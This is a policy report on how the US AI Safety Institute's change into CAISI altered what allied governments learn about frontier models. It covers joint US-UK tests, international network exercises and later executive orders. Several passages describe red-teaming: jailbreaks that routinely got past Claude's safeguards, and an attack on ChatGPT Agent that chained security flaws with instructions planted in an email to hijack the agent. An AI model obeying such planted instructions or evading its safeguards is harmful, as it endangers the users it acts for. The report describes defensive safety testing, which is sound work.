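# How the change from the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI affected what allied governments learn about frontier AI

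## What allied governments received from Washington before June 2025

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. It was called the US AI Safety Institute from 2023 until 3 June 2025, when the department renamed it and gave it a mandate centred on national security, competition and American influence over standards.

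The change mattered abroad because the office had foreign partners. Britain tested unreleased American models alongside it, and both belonged to an international network of testing bodies with eight other governments. Before June 2025, allies received less than the word "partnership" in the announcements of the time suggests. What they received then is the baseline for judging the effects of the 2025 change. It is easy to blame that change for the effects of later decisions, because in 2026 the Commerce Department and the White House put conditions on foreign access to particular American models.

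### Why governments depend on others, and for what

Most of the companies that build frontier models are American. Governments elsewhere can buy access after release, but by then everyone else has the model too. The released version also has safeguards that make the model refuse or block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* acknowledges that these safeguards can lead testers to underestimate what a model can do.

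*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's paper on its new testing body, says that companies ran most evaluations of the most advanced AI systems themselves, and that outsiders, including governments, could not verify the results. It also says that developers had no clear channel for telling a government what they knew. It argues that only a state can run certain national security tests, because they require very sensitive knowledge. But the institute's work would still "depend on access to frontier AI systems". Companies had pledged priority access to the institute's predecessor, and ministers said they would seek the same for the institute.

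A foreign government can receive four kinds of thing, and different people have the power to withhold each.

Access to the model is the most valuable. Testers ask it their own questions, ideally before release and with the safeguards reduced. The company grants this access, though its own government may be able to forbid it.

Test results save the recipient the work of testing, but the recipient has to trust the tester, who may owe the company confidentiality.

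Test methods are question sets, scoring rules and the software that runs a model through a task. Institutes can share them fairly freely because they need not contain company secrets. A government can use them to test any model it has access to, but no others.

Finally, allied governments could read the "system cards" or "model cards" that developers publish when they release a model. These are public, and the company chooses what goes in them. In its card for o1, a model released in December 2024, OpenAI mentioned that the US and UK institutes had evaluated a version of the model but did not include their findings.

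### Two institutes in one week

The American and British institutes both date from the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in early November 2023. On 1 November the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the American institute in a speech there and, according to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*, committed it to a formal partnership with the British one. The next day Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (AISI under either name). The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes it as the permanent form of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that already had an initial £100 million in funding.

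The UK's AISI was not a regulator and had no say over whether a company released a model. One of its three core functions was to exchange information with "national and international actors" on a voluntary basis. The UK government said that the institute would share results with other countries where companies were going to deploy the models, if it could do so safely and appropriately.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) said the institute would work with similar institutes in "ally and partner nations". It would also help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers environments in which to test for emerging risks. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo later named Elizabeth Kelly as its first director, according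 to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. The institute depended on President Biden's direction and on the executive order on AI that he signed the week of the 2023 announcement, and the next president could withdraw both.

### The April 2024 agreement between the United States and Britain

Raimondo and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. Nearly all of its terms are statements of intent. According to the official summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intend to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including the underlying methods and infrastructure; carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model; collaborate on technical research; explore staff exchanges; and share information "across the breadth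 of their activities".

That last item is the widest, but sharing must accord with national laws and regulations, "and contracts". The most important contracts here are those with the companies. If a developer lets one institute see a model under a confidentiality agreement, the memorandum does not override that agreement, so the companies kept a say over what one government could tell the other about their products.

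The accounts differ on access to models. The UK AI Safety Institute's one-sentence notice, *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, lists shared model access among the things the agreement would bring. The official summary does not mention it, and neither does the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), a ministerial statement that repeats the summary almost line for line. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the American side spoke of sharing "vital information" about capabilities and risks, which is a promise about findings. The institutes probably hoped to test the same models side by side wherever a company agreed. It is hard to see how they could have promised each other more, since the companies controlled access.

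An early exchange under the agreement went from London to Washington. The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) had started pre-release testing (testing before a company makes a model available to customers) by its third progress report, when it said it had been operating for almost eight months. Before Anthropic released the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, AISI tested a near-final version. According to Anthropic, AISI shared its results with the US AI Safety Institute under a memorandum of understanding that the partnership had made possible.

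How much AISI could see is less clear. A commentator inferred in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that the British testers had only the shallowest access, because Anthropic would have advertised anything deeper and because it described its techniques for getting past the model's refusals as internal. This argument from silence proves little, but it is reasonable to worry that testers with limited access and time may miss abilities that users find later.

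### The company agreements and the joint tests of late 2024

The American institute got its own access to models in August 2024, when it signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each memorandum as a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release, and to do research with the company on evaluating and reducing risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the agreements as not legally binding. The only foreign partner named in NIST's announcement was Britain's AISI, with which the US institute planned to work "in close collaboration" when giving the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Britain thus had a part in the advice, but its access to the models still depended on its own dealings with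 the companies.

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes then jointly tested two models before release, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released on 22 October 2024) and OpenAI's o1 (released on 5 December). The tests were joint in a limited sense, and MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) put the word in quotation marks. Each institute ran its own tests in the same limited window, the two compared methods and interpretations, and both gave their findings to the company before release.

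The 2024 technical report on Claude by US AISI and UK AISI describes the testing procedure. Staff first ran trial versions on a small development set of tasks and checked the output for faults in their own set-up. They then adjusted prompts and software, ran the full set, and reviewed the results. In many tests the model worked as an agent. Software gave it a task and a list of tools, the model proposed a command, and the software ran it in an isolated computer and returned the output. This repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps.

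The scores below come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, except for the British hacking result on o1, which comes from the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). The figure in brackets is the score of the best model the institute used for comparison.

| Test | Tester | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
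|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% (29%) | 46% (46%) |
| Improving a machine-learning model, average score | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Both the findings and the models were modest by the standards of 2026. OpenAI's o1 stood out for solving three cryptography challenges that none of the comparison models had solved. The version that the institutes received had trouble using software tools, which they had to work around, and it lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public release. NIST's summary page gives o1 36% on the British apprentice-level challenges, while the technical report gives 46%. The lower figure is most likely a copying error, since it matches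 Claude's from a month earlier, but a foreign official who read only the summary would have concluded that o1 trailed its rivals on that test.

The institutes also tested Claude's safeguards, which they did not do in the o1 exercise. The US institute tried publicly known "jailbreaks", inputs that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, and got past the safeguards in most cases. AISI used both public and private jailbreaks and could routinely get past them. NIST said these results were consistent with earlier research on other systems.

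Only the US institute published results in biology. It tested Claude on a subset of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Claude scored well below human experts on everything except questions about tables in research papers, though with bioinformatics software it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. AISI also ran biological tests on both models but withheld the findings "at this time", in the wording of the reports. The April agreement allowed AISI to share those findings privately with the Americans, so Washington may have seen them. Every other ally had only the published reports.

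Two governments learned something about each model before its release, and the other allies learned part of it only afterwards. The results on Claude appeared on 19 November, four weeks after its release, and those on o1 appeared thirteen days after its release. Both came with a warning that the findings were preliminary and did not indicate whether a model was safe to release. The sources do not suggest that the other allies were entitled to more.

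In the o1 exercise, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the US institute with hacking, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. Security agencies were therefore part of the American testing before the institute's mandate changed. For its hacking tests, the US institute adapted a public set of challenges to run on Inspect, AISI's own evaluation software. Some methods therefore went from London to Washington, as did some of the first results on Claude.

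### The Network

Raimondo announced the plan for a wider group in May 2024, during the AI summit in Seoul. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* listed the institutes of Britain, Japan, Canada and Singapore, and the European AI Office, as existing collaborators of the US institute. The group first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), which has since dropped "safety" from its name. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the US AI Safety Institute as first chair.

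In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose four areas for common work: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, best practices for testing, shared approaches to interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The work on testing bears most directly on what allies could learn. The members wrote that it "may include" joint exercises and the sharing of results from domestic evaluations, "as appropriate". They also qualified each of the other three areas with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". A member could therefore test an unreleased model and tell the others nothing without breaking any commitment in the statement.

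In the Network's first joint test, between October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, so no company had to grant them access. They used three public benchmarks: school mathematics problems, a reading exercise with some unanswerable questions, and a set of questions in fourteen languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* says the first two were probably too easy to tell strong models apart, which the members accepted because they were interested in the testing process.

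The way each institute ran the tests affected the scores considerably. On the mathematics problems, Singapore at first got 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, with the same model and the same questions. The teams exchanged code and output logs and traced the differences to how the software picked the answer out of the model's text and how long that text could be. Singapore's figure then rose to 96.2%. On the reading exercise, the United States scored 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3, largely because the Americans had spent more effort on their prompts. If an ally receives another institute's score without the method, the score may reflect the testers' prompts as much as the model's ability. This is a good argument for sharing methods, as the Network did. Nobody got access to an unreleased model through the Network, and the results concerned a model that every member could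 have tested alone.

On the same occasion, the US announced a body with no foreign members. NIST's *FACT SHEET* on the launch introduces the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), to be led by the US AI Safety Institute with experts from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. It would test models for risks in areas such as nuclear security, biology and cyber, and its stated aims included American leadership in AI. The most sensitive US testing was therefore moving to a US-only group seven months before the institute changed its name.

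The 2024 arrangements gave allies no rights. The memorandum with Britain and the Network's mission statement list intentions. The companies admitted testers voluntarily and could stop, and a new Commerce Secretary could let the cooperation lapse without any change in the law. The cooperation worked as well as it did because the people in charge on both sides of the Atlantic supported it.

### Signs of change, January to May 2025

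Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, under which the institute had been created. The institute survived the revocation. By 8 February, Reuters' *Trump, DeepSeek in focus as nations gather at Paris AI summit* (2025) had listed the revocation among his first acts and cast doubt on whether Washington would reach consensus with other nations on AI.

The next summit after Seoul opened in Paris on 10 February, and the Network had been working towards it since San Francisco. Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported, citing three unnamed sources, that the institute's technical staff would not attend. Vice President JD Vance led the delegation, which included members of the White House's science and technology office. The institute's absence suggests that the new administration had little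 wish for it to speak for the United States abroad, though governments choose delegations for many reasons and the decision did not cut any channel between the institutes. According to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), the French-hosted summit also turned almost entirely from safety, the theme at Bletchley Park, to competition and economic growth.

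The Network presented its second joint test in Paris on 11 and 12 February. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it. The United States had been one of three leaders in November, but the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) lists it this time among several members that gave "input and analysis" on the cybersecurity part. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, leaves the United States out of its list of participants, but the department updated that page as late as June 2026, and the Network's own report is better evidence. The members may simply have been taking turns as leaders, but the United States contributed less to this test than to the one in November.

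The second exercise was more ambitious than the first. The members translated test questions into ten languages, producing 6,000 new prompts, and used them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The questions covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. Human reviewers found that the automatic graders made errors, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. France contributed a benchmark for the cybersecurity tests, and Britain ran it on Inspect. Having learned from the November exercise, the members agreed on prompts and software before they began, so they had much less work reconciling results afterwards.

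Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same month, almost four months before Washington took "safety" out of its own institute's name. The UK institute's old mission, on its *About us* page, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It now describes its mission as equipping governments, in the plural, with a scientific understanding of the risks, which if anything makes sharing more central. The loss of the word "safety" alone is therefore a poor guide to how much either institute would tell its partners.

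## The new mandate of June 2025 and the testing system built on it

On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* is about a page long and contains his reasons for the change, a list of six tasks and a sentence on where the centre would sit. None of the tasks is to inform allied governments. Foreign governments come up once in the list, as the source of regulation that CAISI should guard against.

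The omission does not forbid anything. The statement does not cancel the April 2024 memorandum with Britain or withdraw the United States from the Network, and the earlier institute's promises to allies were loose anyway. But a small office tends to do the tasks on its list, so each item affects what it can easily share with partners abroad.

### The six tasks, seen from abroad

Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint is hard to reconcile with the institute he was renaming, which tested unreleased models only with the companies' agreement. He made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and research on commercial AI. Companies that deal with a single office may show it more of their models, which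 would give it more to pass on to allies, but they also expect a point of contact to keep what they share confidential, so allies could end up learning less.

The list of CAISI's tasks begins with work the earlier institute also did. CAISI is to work with other parts of NIST on guidelines for the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards. Foreign governments can read such documents as soon as NIST publishes them, so the change could do little to reduce what they learn from this work.

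CAISI is also to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security. This was good news for allies, because a foreign partner needs no American security clearance to read an unclassified result, though the company may still object. According to the statement, CAISI will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Britain's AISI had tested models for hacking and biology in 2024, so the two institutes still had common ground. The word "demonstrable" seems meant to exclude dangers that nobody could yet show in a test, such as a future model that escapes its makers' control. The list is open-ended, and a determined director could treat many other risks as matters of national security, but a government that worried mainly about loss of control could no longer assume that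 Washington was studying it.

Two of the tasks concern rivals. CAISI is to assess the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It is also to look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. Lutnick named no adversary, but China is the obvious one. Washington has good reason to share these results, because it would like its allies to avoid Chinese models. But allied institutes can download many Chinese models and test them without American help, while they cannot get unreleased American models on their own. The mandate therefore gives CAISI the most reason to share results about models that allies can often test themselves.

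The phrase about "foreign AI systems" is broader than the one about adversaries and could cover systems from Mistral, the French company whose model the Network had tested four months earlier. A French official might reasonably have wondered whether CAISI saw France as a partner or a competitor.

CAISI is to coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Intelligence Community to develop evaluation methods and run tests. Security agencies had already helped the US institute test o1, so the change was one of degree. It could still affect the exchange of test methods, which had worked best for allies. If an intelligence agency writes test questions from classified material, CAISI cannot send them to Singapore or Kenya, and they can reach London only through channels the intelligence agencies control.

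The last task, and the most awkward for partners, is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help "ensure US dominance of international AI standards". The European Union belongs to the Network and has a law regulating AI. American staff who might compare test results with the European AI Office now also had the job of resisting the rules that office enforces. A European official who asked CAISI about a weakness in an American model had to consider how the US government might interpret the question.

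The clause on standards is less hostile to partners than it sounds. The United States would struggle to dominate the Network without attending its meetings, so the clause gives CAISI a reason to stay and contribute methods, though not to share findings about particular models.

The U.S. Department of Commerce also says that CAISI will remain in NIST and work with other Commerce bureaus, including the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. The mention of BIS probably attracted little notice abroad in 2025. A year later, the department used its export powers to cut foreign users off from two Anthropic models.

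The 2025 list omits the work with allies' institutes, standards for authenticating AI-generated content and test environments for researchers that the department had promised in 2023. The word "safety" appears only in the institute's old name. The emphasis on national security was not new. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* presents the TRAINS Taskforce of November 2024 as a way both to maintain American leadership and to deal with risks to "public safety". Lutnick kept the aim of maintaining American leadership but dropped the phrase "public safety".

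### What continued, and the agreements of May 2026

On 10 June 2025 NIST (2025) told its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, an advisory panel, that CAISI would remain within the agency. The next month the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which gave presidential backing to government testing of models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the plan directs CAISI to be part of an "AI evaluations ecosystem" and to lead the assessment of models for national security. It also tells regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. The plan thus widened the audience for CAISI's tests, but only to American regulators.

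On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that CAISI had renegotiated its "previously announced partnerships" to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. Tom's Hardware identifies the earlier partners as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agreements dated from 2024. It concludes that every major American developer was now taking part, although Meta is not on the list.

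According to the release, a company gives CAISI a model before the public can use it, often with the safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other agencies may join the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Experts on the TRAINS Taskforce regularly give feedback. The company may then improve its product, but the agreements do not require it to. CAISI may examine the model again after it becomes public.

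Testers who can switch off a model's refusals can find out what a user could get from it after breaking the safeguards, while an allied government with only the public version has to break the safeguards itself to learn the same thing.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. The earlier institute had published pre-release results on two models in late 2024. The comparison favors CAISI but is rough, because the 40 may include tests done after release, and NIST neither lists the models nor gives any results. Even so, American officials were clearly seeing more models than before, under agreements with more companies.

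The release names no foreign partner. When NIST announced the first agreements in August 2024, it gave Britain's AISI a part in the feedback to the companies. In May 2026 the agency said the agreements were for information-sharing, voluntary improvements to products and "a clear understanding in government", meaning the American government, of AI capabilities and international competition. The change of wording fits the mandate, but it does not prove that cooperation with Britain had ended, since a press release on company contracts need not mention it.

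The provision for classified testing goes beyond the 2025 statement, which asked CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations. Under the 2024 memorandum, the main obstacles to sharing were company contracts and national law. If a test is run in a classified environment, officials also have to decide whether a foreign recipient may see the result, and NIST staff may not make that decision.

The TRAINS Taskforce grew in the same period, and by May 2026 its participants came from more than ten agencies, according to NIST. Besides the three subjects in Lutnick's statement, it covers nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members work together on developing tests, assessing risks and "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The taskforce spreads knowledge of unreleased models much more widely within the US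 government than before, but NIST mentions no foreign participants.

Carvao (2025) argued a month after the renaming that it marked a change in national priorities, from public accountability and reducing long-term risk to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. By contrast, Tom's Hardware wrote in May 2026 that the rhetoric had shifted but the centre had largely kept its core function of testing frontier models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

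The record supports the second view on testing. The centre had the same parent agency, the same kind of voluntary agreement and more models to examine. In July 2025 Carvao had little to go on except the wording, and the centre did not end up testing less. But the claim of continuity rests on the three risks that Lutnick chose. The earlier institute had also measured how well models could improve other machine-learning models, which does not obviously fit any of the three. Neither view addresses what an ally most needs to know, which is how widely CAISI shares its results, since it could run the same tests as before and tell fewer people what it found.

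The agreements also show that CAISI's technical work could continue despite political disputes. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits between Anthropic and the government were still open in May. Anthropic nevertheless kept its testing agreement with CAISI. This suggests that both sides found the centre useful, though CAISI was less protected from politics in the choice of its director.

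### Classified benchmarks and an unpublished framework

A few weeks after the voluntary agreements began, the White House built a second system alongside them. Tom's Hardware reported in May that the administration was considering a mandatory review of models before release, and that Anthropic's Mythos model had prompted the idea. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, instead kept participation voluntary.

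In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu describes how the testing works. A small group of national security officials builds a classified process for measuring how good a model is at advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has authority over the standards and decides which models meet them and become "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access before the models go to "trusted partners", a selected group that includes operators of critical infrastructure. Other customers get access later.

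Liu objects that the same official sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so no outsider with technical knowledge can catch a mistake. She proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres do not depend on money from AI companies and already have secure facilities. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, as they do when they authorise commercial cloud services. Liu concedes that an extra assessor would cost time and money. She also points out that the order contains no criteria for trusted partners, and proposes that NIST publish the qualifications after consulting the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency.

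Her proposals would improve the American system without telling allies much more, because the assessors would be American contractors working under the same secrecy. Published criteria would help a little more, since a foreign government or power station operator could see whether it had any chance of early access. An allied institute currently does not know how capable a model must be to count as covered. When Washington issues no warning, the institute therefore cannot tell whether a model passed, fell below the threshold, or was never submitted by its developer.

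The order also moved authority away from CAISI. Lutnick's 2025 statement had given the centre the lead in unclassified tests of dangerous capabilities, including cyber. Under the order, the NSA's director has the decisive say on cyber, and Liu's suggestion that NIST should write the criteria implies that NIST lacked that role. The effects on allies therefore cannot all be attributed to CAISI's mandate, which made secrecy more likely by bringing in the intelligence agencies but did not require a classified benchmark. The White House added that requirement a year later.

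A framework for the voluntary tests followed in early August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a White House official as saying that it was complete by its deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun. Before a model reaches the wider public, the tests measure whether it can carry out cyberattacks. AI agents had broken into real companies only weeks earlier. Those break-ins demonstrated a danger that the phrase "demonstrable risks" had seemed to leave out in 2025, at least in the form of models attacking systems without permission.

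The White House did not publish the framework. CBS News (2026) found on 10 September, more than a month later, that it was still not public. Officials may have good reason to keep the questions in a hacking test secret, since a company could train its model to do badly on questions it knew in advance. That reason is much weaker for the rules on who tests which models, when, and who learns the results, which a foreign government would want to read. Without those rules, an allied institute could not know whether the framework gave it any role.

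### Directors, money and legal standing

CAISI had three heads within four months in 2026. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, took the job in April and lost it four days later. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, reported that his links to Anthropic worried White House officials during the administration's dispute with the company. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the post. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and had been a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government.

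Fall resigned in July after about three months. The department made NIST's director, Arvind Raman, acting head, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. A department official told reporters that everyone had understood from the outset that Fall's appointment was interim. That is possible, but NIST gave no hint of this when it quoted him as "CAISI Director" in May. Commerce officials expected to name a successor within weeks, but the centre still had no permanent director in November.

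Turnover in the centre's leadership affects foreign institutes more than companies. Companies have written agreements and models that the government wants to see, while Britain has a memorandum of intentions, which depends on someone in Washington being willing to respond. Each new head has to decide again how much to share and with whom, and an acting head who also runs NIST may prefer to leave such decisions to a successor. Burns's removal was a particular warning to the centre's foreign partners, because the White House had evidently influenced the choice of director of a Commerce Department office.

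CAISI also has a small budget. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. The article calls the centre "tiny" and reports departures, but gives no staff numbers. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The budget gap makes an exchange with Britain more attractive to CAISI than the 2025 mandate suggests, because a partner could share the work. AISI has more money for developing tests, while CAISI has agreements with five developers and help from cleared experts across the US government. However, CAISI may lack the people to write up its results for AISI.

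No statute protects CAISI. Lutnick created it by announcement, just as his predecessor had created the institute, and another secretary could abolish it in the same way. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A committee vote is an early stage, and although legal standing would make the centre harder to close, it would not by itself require the centre to share information with allies.

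By December lawmakers had made more ambitious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican among its three sponsors, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. A regulator with these powers would no longer need a company's consent to see a model, but it would probably learn things that American law would stop it from sharing abroad.

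### The Super Intelligence Force, October to December 2026

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the order does not require changes to existing contracts. By 12 October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Hashim and colleagues still called it CAISI in December. The new name matters much less to foreign partners than the new lines of authority that came with it.

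In early October Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which answers to the president and his chief of staff. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. None of the listed leaders is from the Commerce Department. The Force had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do. Its charter also calls for a review of how the government learns of breaches and hacks involving AI.

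A week later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A Commerce official said that six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick had invited the two men to manage the centre jointly with him. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with Commerce.

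The Associated Press reported a looser arrangement on 8 November. Two former officials said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This account and the previous one may describe stages of the same plan. Both rest on anonymous officials, and neither shows that the centre formally left NIST. If they are right, the people who ran CAISI's tests formally worked for one body but took direction from another, which leaves a foreign institute unsure whose permission it needs.

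Cairncross lost his post in November. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that Clayton, the head of American intelligence, would do the job until the Senate confirmed Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Unless the administration had changed the October plan, Clayton had therefore become one of the two officials to whom CAISI's senior staff answered. A White House official said Clayton had worked closely on cybersecurity and AI with the cyber director's office, the science office, the National Security Council, the NSA, the Treasury and the Pentagon's research side. The official did not mention Commerce, but the list may not have been complete, and CAISI's views could reach Clayton through Kratsios's office.

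Critics who spoke to the Associated Press feared that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute in New York, argued that treating model safety as a national security matter invites executive discretion and secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others thought that having staff who worked closer to Trump might bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. A better-funded CAISI with influence over the president would in principle be a more valuable partner for Britain, but its closeness to him would also make each exchange a political decision.

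The evidence that CAISI became more secretive is stronger than the evidence that it gained influence. CAISI had stopped publishing its evaluations by August, when members of Congress began to ask why, so the October changes cannot have caused it to stop. No report up to early December describes new funding for the centre or a role for it in the Force. CAISI had kept its testing work, and in October Reuters still described it as part of the administration's framework for testing models before deployment.

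The Force meanwhile promoted a kind of oversight in which CAISI has no obvious part. On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Force gave developers until 31 December to hire the auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) adds that the companies were to form internal monitoring teams by the end of the year, and that an independent committee overseeing compliance was to meet by 31 January 2027. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked in the Associated Press story what role government testing would still have if the companies also set up their own evaluators.

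The auditors could leave allied governments knowing less, or they could give them a new source of information. Auditors may learn things about unreleased models that companies do not tell CAISI, and a private contract gives a foreign government no right to that information. But auditors work for the companies, and a company that wanted to reassure customers in London or Tokyo could let its auditor brief the government there. No American office would need to pass the information on, although Washington could still use its export powers if it wanted to prevent the exchange.

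## What CAISI has shared since: joint tests with Britain and published evaluations

After the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, Britain's AISI could still take part in some of its tests, and anyone could still read the evaluations it published. The joint tests of 2024 examined unreleased American models, but every evaluation CAISI is known to have published since the change is of a Chinese model.

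### Testing the safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described work that the two institutes had done on their systems. The companies had let the testers look for ways around the safeguards, fixed the weaknesses the testers found and let them try again.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the two institutes worked on different problems at the company. CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. OpenAI gave CAISI early access so that its staff could learn how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown security flaws that, in some circumstances, could have let an attacker take over the agent's computer session and pose as the customer on websites where the customer had logged in.

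The CAISI team at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. The team then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

From May 2025, AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological harm. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, the company's internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off individual protections so AISI could probe the others separately. The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August.

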